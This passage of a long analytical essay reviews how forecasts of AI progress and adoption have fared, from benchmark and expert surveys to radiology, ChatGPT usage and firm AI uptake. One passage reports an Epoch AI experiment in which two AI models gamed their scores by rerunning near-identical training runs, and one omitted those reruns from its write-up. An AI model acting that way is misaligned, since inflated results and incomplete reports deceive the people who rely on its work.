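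In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology. Some of their advantage on AI may have come from general optimism about their own subject, which was right for AI and wrong for the other field. They may also have followed the news more closely. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which the experts may have heard about in time.

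Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

### How forecasters adjusted

An analysis of Metaculus forecasts on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy mentions a July 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions. That study found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who lowered their estimates because of it would have done so shortly before Minerva exceeded forecasts.

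By 2025, errors in benchmark forecasts had mostly disappeared, at least among people who followed the field closely. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median survey forecast of benchmark scores for 2025 was about right. The respondents underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

Superforecasters have since become more optimistic about AI than experts. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a system would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

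The tasks that AI systems can complete at a less demanding 50% success rate have already become much longer. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. The length doubled more than ten times in about four years.

The panel also forecast the longest tasks that systems would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and all three groups gave medians between 3 and 4 hours. That date is less than four weeks away, but the result may be hard to determine. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. To test a system on longer tasks, someone has to find such tasks and estimate how long a person would take to do them.

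ForecastBench compares the forecasting accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates by which three groups expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched that score by mid-2026. The forecasts are still open because they were about beating the score, not matching it, but all three dates now look late.

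### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues first surveyed AI researchers in May and June 2016 and described the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They repeated most of it in 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, a response rate of 15%.

One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked the same about every occupation. Both told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers are claims about what the technology could do. The table shows how the answers changed, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

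| Survey | 10% chance for every task | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year in the six years to mid-2022. It then moved by 13 years between the mid-2022 survey and the next one in late 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. New evidence should change a forecast, but a shift this large in little more than a year shows that the earlier date was not a firm estimate.

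The phrasing of the question mattered even more. In 2023 half the respondents named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put that point 17 years away. The answers of the others, who gave probabilities for fixed dates, put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, which is stranger still because an occupation is presumably made up of tasks.

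Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the expected dates for 15 were later in the newer surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift was one year. Researchers in 2022 therefore seem to have thought that their predecessors' forecasts were too early for most tasks, and a year later they began to change their minds.

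The largest error so far concerns mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 survey, gives AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, by about 2050. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day.

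The survey's full wording required AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the approach until, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so on a strict reading this proof doesn't meet the milestone. But the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could make a system do it within a year. It would be surprising if AI took until 2050 to manage without such guidance, so the forecast looks more than twenty years too late.

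Ordinary benchmark scores gave little warning of later gains. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that an Anthropic model scored below 10% in early 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and that a later model, Claude Fable 5, scored 88%.

### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Deep learning, the technique behind these systems, trains large networks of simple units on examples. In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the technique, published an essay in Nautilus titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. People have argued about the title ever since, but the essay makes many separate claims, some of which have proved much more accurate than others.

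| Marcus's claim in 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI has not replaced a single radiologist | Largely held; hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
| Making models larger may already be bringing diminishing returns, including in reasoning | Failed |
| GPT-3 can't combine information from web searches or reason about everyday events | True of GPT-3, but later systems can do both |
| Language models invent authoritative-sounding falsehoods, and nobody has a good solution | Partly held |
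| No machine is close to a robot housekeeper that safely handles a wide range of requests | Seems to have held |
| Trustworthy AI will need explicit rules and symbols as well as deep learning | Disputed |
| Machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language | No agreed test |

Marcus's comments on radiology were a response to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Hinton told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because he said it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. He combined a forecast about the technology with advice that followed only if hospitals also changed how they worked. Marcus wrote that, five years later, the usual view was that radiology had proved harder for machines than it looked.

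The claim about diminishing returns failed almost at once. Marcus wrote only that deep learning "may" be running into limits, but he listed reasoning among the abilities on which larger models were faltering. Sixteen weeks later, Google published the MATH score of Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which is roughly what a believer in larger models and more data would have recommended. Steinhardt found that the next year's gains on MMLU also came mainly from scaling up. Later progress is harder to attribute because companies also changed how they trained their models, and a defender of Marcus could argue that these changes were the new idea he had asked for.

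The claim about symbols is difficult to judge because the two sides can describe the same success differently, and the essay gives no test that would settle the argument. Marcus wanted hybrid systems, in which a neural network works alongside a program that manipulates symbols by fixed rules. The Riemann proof relied on Lean, which manipulates symbols in this way when it checks a step. Marcus's supporters could therefore count the proof as a hybrid success, while his opponents could reply that a neural network did the creative work and Lean only checked it.

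In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviewed his essay claim by claim and marked most of the claims as still true. He called it "right on the money" and said he would have changed little except the examples and, slightly, the title. He explained that the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough, and he described it the same way in a later interview with Communications of the ACM.

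That is a fair account of much of the essay, whose text made weaker claims than its title. But the reply overstated the essay's accuracy in places. Marcus wrote in March 2024 that there was still no commercial rollout of driverless cars, when Waymo was already charging passengers for driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. The essay also gave no dates for its claims about the future, so he could keep marking a claim such as "a long way" as still true every year.

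### Forecasts of autonomous AI research

Predictions that AI would soon do AI research by itself have tended to be too early. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Lifland and others. In it, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they far exceed human abilities within a few years. According to a blog review by the technology company Apolo, Kokotajlo and Lifland went back in February 2026 to grade their predictions for 2025, and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had assumed. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about three.

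In 2021, Lifland was also among the forecasters who greatly underestimated how well AI systems would do on the MATH benchmark. He has since made a much smaller error in the other direction.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, but he didn't provide a test for what counts as intern-level.

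*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI told two AI models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with the gains from a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that method.

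GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, achieved 35% of those gains on a generous count. Its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up. This gives some support to Marcus's complaint about trust, since a person would have to check everything such a researcher reported.

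Newer models were hard to test in the same way because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training and could remember the method instead of inventing it. They still did not fully match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also difficult.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Whether their result counts as slow depends on the forecast used for comparison. It is disappointing compared with *AI 2027*. But the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042, and their forecast may still prove far too cautious.

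Sceptics have also misjudged the timing of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

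### Freelance work

Benchmarks such as MATH consist of short questions with known answers, and a system could do well on them without being able to do a job. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

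In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than 16 times the score from 13 months earlier. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

The rise resembles those on LAMBADA and MATH, where scores also rose from under 10% to about half within a year or so. Forecasters should therefore give a sudden rise on a new benchmark a substantial probability, even if the first scores are very low. That probability is hard to estimate because people remember the benchmarks that AI mastered quickly. Progress on the altered pictures in Steinhardt's contest, for example, was slower than forecast.

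The model that scored 41.3% also left most of the projects undone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested that model and five others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even a perfect score would be evidence only of what AI can do, not of how many clients would hire it.

### How near is a proof that P ≠ NP?

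One of the most important open questions in computer science is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check, but filling in a very large one may take an enormous amount of computation. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026) described the question as still open on 3 December 2026.

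Two leading researchers disagree about how long the P versus NP problem will stay open. After a week of new AI results, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far away. Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he kept to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

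Fortnow's forecast is easier to refute than Aaronson's, because a single proof in Fortnow's lifetime would disprove it, while Aaronson's has no deadline. They could score their disagreement by each giving a probability that Lean will have checked a proof by the end of 2030. Suppose Aaronson said 60% and Fortnow 3%. Their Brier scores would be 0.16 and 0.94 if a proof arrived in time, and 0.36 and 0.001 if none did.

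Since 2021, people who expected little from AI in mathematics have usually been wrong, which favors Aaronson. But Fortnow doubts that a workable approach to P versus NP exists, and the Riemann proof doesn't show that one does.

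## Forecasts of how fast AI would be used

Since 2021, most forecasts of what AI would be able to do have been too low. Forecasts of how much people would use it, and what that use would change, have been wrong both ways, some too high and others too low. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary within a few years, but hospitals now employ more of them. OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to attract a modest audience, but it passed a billion weekly users in less than four years.

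### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists and called his five-year forecast "completely obvious". In *Should I have become a radiologist?*, the radiologist Ameya Kawthalkar dates the remarks to 24 November 2016. Inside Story quotes a longer version, in which Hinton added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, changed this hedge to "10 at most". The difference no longer matters much, because the ten years have also passed.

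The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates Hinton's claim about the technology's ability to read images from his advice, which relied on a claim about adoption, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists.

Hinton's claim about the technology was partly right. In 2017, researchers at Stanford reported that their system CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, an AI tool saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But each result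 covers one kind of image, and Hinton did not say which images or which radiologists he meant.

The adoption claim was wrong. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Mayo is a single, unusually prosperous employer, but CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that radiology employment will grow 5% nationally between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts average pay at $571,000 in 2025, so employers were evidently still competing for radiologists.

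One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and reported in 2013 that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and supervise scans. If a task takes up a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, total output per worker rises by a factor of

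$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With $s = 0.36$ and $k = 2$, a radiologist could handle 22% more work. Growth in demand for radiology of 2% a year would absorb that gain in ten years. Even if reading images took no time, output would rise by only 56%. The experts CNN interviewed attribute rising demand to doctors ordering more scans and to an ageing population. Faster reading could also encourage doctors to order more scans.

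Law and regulation slow replacement further. Even if software is more accurate than a doctor, a hospital that wanted it to read scans on its own would need regulators to authorise it for that purpose, insurers to pay for its readings, and somebody to accept liability for a missed tumour.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been too optimistic about the speed of change, The Decoder reports. He still thought he had the direction right, and said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". That may be true, but it is a claim about AI helping radiologists, and his original advice made sense only if AI replaced them.

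A US doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, the supply of new ones would have run out around 2021, while demand was still rising. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic of knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### ChatGPT and the billionth user

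OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. A million people signed up within five days.

OpenAI's staff knew the technology better than anyone else. Developers had been able to use similar models for months, so the main new feature was a free web page where anyone could type a question. The staff underestimated the effect of that page by at least a factor of ten.

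The table uses OpenAI's own counts, as reported in a Korean news article, 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026), and a Chinese one, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

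OpenAI first underestimated demand, then overestimated it. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that the company had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It reached that number seven months late, a delay that 문 attributes to competition from Google and Anthropic.

The same figures show how easily a forecaster can misjudge the ceiling of an S-curve. ChatGPT gained about 25 million weekly users each month between October 2025 and February 2026, then about 20 million a month until July. Someone fitting a curve in July could reasonably have concluded that the number of weekly users was levelling off at a little over a billion. ChatGPT then gained more than 60 million a month until November.

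News reports often compare ChatGPT with Facebook, but they disagree about how long Facebook took to reach a billion users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The longer figure is right, since Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012. Facebook counted anyone who visited at least once a month, an easier standard to meet than the weekly use counted for ChatGPT.

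ChatGPT had advantages that Facebook lacked. Far more people were online in 2022 than in 2004, and most of them already carried a phone that could run ChatGPT. It also depends much less on network effects, because a chatbot can answer a person's questions even if nobody else uses it.

Most ChatGPT users don't pay. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from 3 December 2026, ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, about 8% of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users. In February, OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so paid use has grown faster than total use.

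### Firms forecasting themselves

The US Census Bureau has collected forecasts of AI use every two weeks since September 2023. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau sends the questions to 200,000 of them each round. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025. The survey asks whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to use AI in the next six months, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the use firms report six months later.

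*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. Use grew more slowly than firms expected at first, then faster, and then about as fast as expected. The table combines the paper's results, as reported by TechInformed, with figures from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the biweekly results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The November 2025 expectation comes from Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank.

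| Date of forecast | Expected six months later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share of firms using AI grows by more than 25% | It grew by 14% |
| Early 2025 | About 9% of firms use AI | In line by the end of June |
| November 2025 | About 21% | 20.6% in mid-May 2026 |
| Early April 2026 | No more than 23% | 24.6% in early October 2026 |

*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary from BEA, the government agency where Highfill and Samuels work, describes the forecasts as within two percentage points of the result on average. But only 3.7% of firms used AI when the survey began, so an error of two points would have been more than half of that share.

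A fairer test is to compare the firms' forecasts with a forecast of no change. In 2023 the firms did little better, if at all. They expected growth of over 25% and the result was 14%, so their error was about as large as if they had expected no growth. Their November 2025 forecast was much better than a no-change forecast. Use then stood at 17.3%, so predicting no change by May would have missed by 3.3 points, while the firms missed by about 0.7.

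Firms also anticipated that AI use would accelerate. Goldschlag found that the share expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. Fitting a curve to past usage could not have predicted the acceleration, because it wasn't yet in the data. Managers may have known about budgets and trial projects that had not started.

These forecasts are easier than most in this field because each firm predicts its own behavior only half a year ahead, and many of the firms that expect to use AI already do. Predicted national totals can also match actual ones even when individual firms are wrong, because firms that abandon their plans offset firms that adopt AI unexpectedly. Accuracy varied greatly between industries, and TechInformed reports that finance and professional services still underestimated their growth in late 2025.

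#### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". A shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share of firms using AI rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November. A forecast at the start of 2025 that at least 15% of firms would use AI by the end of the year would have been wrong under the old wording but right under the new one.

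The second change was to the question's wording. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how an executive order from President Trump led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" from 19 October 2026. The new question explains that the term used to be AI. According to Kent Applied, measured use was 24.6% in the last round before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms were unsure whether they used AI, compared with Allen's 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase in unsure firms.

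Other surveys give very different figures for adoption. Allen reports that, at the end of 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms, but those with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce and use AI the most. If one firm with 91 workers uses AI and nine one-person firms don't, 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that has.

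FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That figure seems to describe customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, who are unlikely to be typical of all US firms. A judge could therefore call a prediction that "half of businesses will use AI by 2026" right or wrong depending on which data they picked.

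### More code, but not as much more software

Even an accurate count of AI users doesn't measure what they produce. Software is a good place to compare use with output, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. AI eventually wrote about 90% of pull requests.

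The extra code roughly doubled each reviewer's load. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

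The steady reversal rate is some evidence that quality did not collapse. But a company reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem. With fewer people looking, some problems may take longer to find. The study also can't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

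The formula from radiology gives one possible explanation. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to ship it. This is only an illustration, since the 2.8 figure comes from the largest effect in the study, a 180% increase, and developers may also have written code that no release needed. Downloads are further limited because people have only so much time for new software.

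Many users also use AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI made someone 25% more productive for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, their total output would rise by less than 1%.

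Unsurprisingly, then, nine in ten of these executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports similar US census figures, with 95.7% of firms seeing no change in total employment from AI over six months and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. That question went to all firms, most of which did not use AI, so the result is weak evidence about the heaviest users. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 65% of the uses firms reported covered only one to three tasks.

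On average, the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Researchers will eventually be able to check at least which group was right about whether employment would rise or fall.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a general explanation for such gaps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades, and they expected AI's largest economic effects to take that long too. They divided the process into four stages:

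- invention, when researchers develop a new method, such as a better language model;
- innovation, when companies turn it into products;
- adoption, when people and firms start using the products;
- diffusion, when organisations, laws and habits change around them.

Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee the same speed at the next. A laboratory can release a much better model within months, but a hospital still has to find out whether a product built on it is reliable, train its staff, and decide who is responsible for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety rules slow adoption further in dangerous settings, and that they often should.

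Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they rebuilt factories around many small motors, so that each machine could stand wherever the work required. According to figures Goldschlag cites, electricity's share of US manufacturing horsepower rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929.

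Radiology fits the argument well, because AI could read some images as well as specialists long before hospitals changed how they employed radiologists. ChatGPT fits it in part, because the underlying method attracted far fewer people until OpenAI built a convenient product. But the number of people who then used ChatGPT is also the most obvious objection to the argument.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run a regular survey of American adults, found that about 55% had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. By their estimate, personal computers had reached about 20% three years after their first mass-market version, and the internet about 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to an earlier version of this comparison by pointing out that computers were expensive, while a chatbot costs nothing to try, and that many people who have tried one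 rarely use it. Goldschlag adds that other digital products have also spread quickly, such as social media, which went from 5% of American adults in 2005 to over 40% in 2010.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI 2027 team and the writer Scott Alexander objected that institutions could not hold AI back as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because individual doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots without waiting for a formal process. Allen cites early workplace surveys that support this, which found significant AI use without managers' knowledge or approval. Still, a doctor's private use of a chatbot for second opinions does not change how many doctors the hospital employs.

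A harder problem for the normal-technology view is that AI might do some of the adapting itself. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can work through a firm's existing software, and a better agent might rewrite that software or plan the reorganisation. AI companies could also speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the speed of later stages.

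The study by He and colleagues partly supports both sides. The company it examined reorganised its code reviews around AI in little more than a year, much faster than factories adapted to electric motors. But the company did this partly by having fewer people check the code, and a hospital or an airline could not remove human checks so easily.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. For example, a computer can check a mathematical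 proof within a day of its release, but nobody can check a company's reorganisation that way.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much people will have to reorganise to use AI, and counting users can't settle it. The share of working time in which people use AI is a better measure. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying AI researchers, economists and other specialists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024.

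Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share at 5.7% in August 2025. A straight line through those two figures would reach about 16% by mid-2030, close to the panel's forecast, while growth at a constant percentage rate would reach about half of all work hours. Two survey results are too few to choose between those paths, but the paths separate early. The share would pass 10% around the end of 2026 with constant percentage growth, and around August 2027 on the straight line.

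## What larger audits of technology forecasts found

Hinton's advice about radiologists and Gartner's 80% forecast are famous because they missed badly, so they can't show how often forecasts fail. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser complained that writers on both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting pick the examples that suit them. An audit instead collects many forecasts and scores them all by the same rule.

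Audits suggest that failure is common even among forgotten forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

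### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each forecast independently, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

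The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no more than 50% were correct in any other field. He thinks this is because falling costs let more people experiment with computers, and their work lowered costs further.

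The 80% success rate is little reason to trust a forecast that gives a percentage of internet users and a date five years away, even though social networks, virtual worlds, crypto and AI services all run on computers. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were broader. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" has no number attached, and they allowed 33 years for it.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they presumably gave each of the main 100 a higher probability than that. If they gave every one 90%,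 and 45% came true, their Brier score was

$$0.45 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.55 \times 0.9^2 = 0.45$$

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" could mean as little as 65%. That would still give them a score of 0.29.

He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge whether 45% is a good result, because we don't know how difficult the questions were.

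### Forecasting methods and time horizons

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce, led the largest audits. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes her 2012 study for the US Department of Defense. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and found evidence to settle 1,055. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones.

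Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A reader could therefore reasonably believe an engineer who expects a device to work, but doubt the engineer's estimate of when.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects including population, energy and technology. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall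 inside it. Mullins's team checked the outcomes of 435 forecasts and found that 152 (35%) had succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 19% for economic ones.

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
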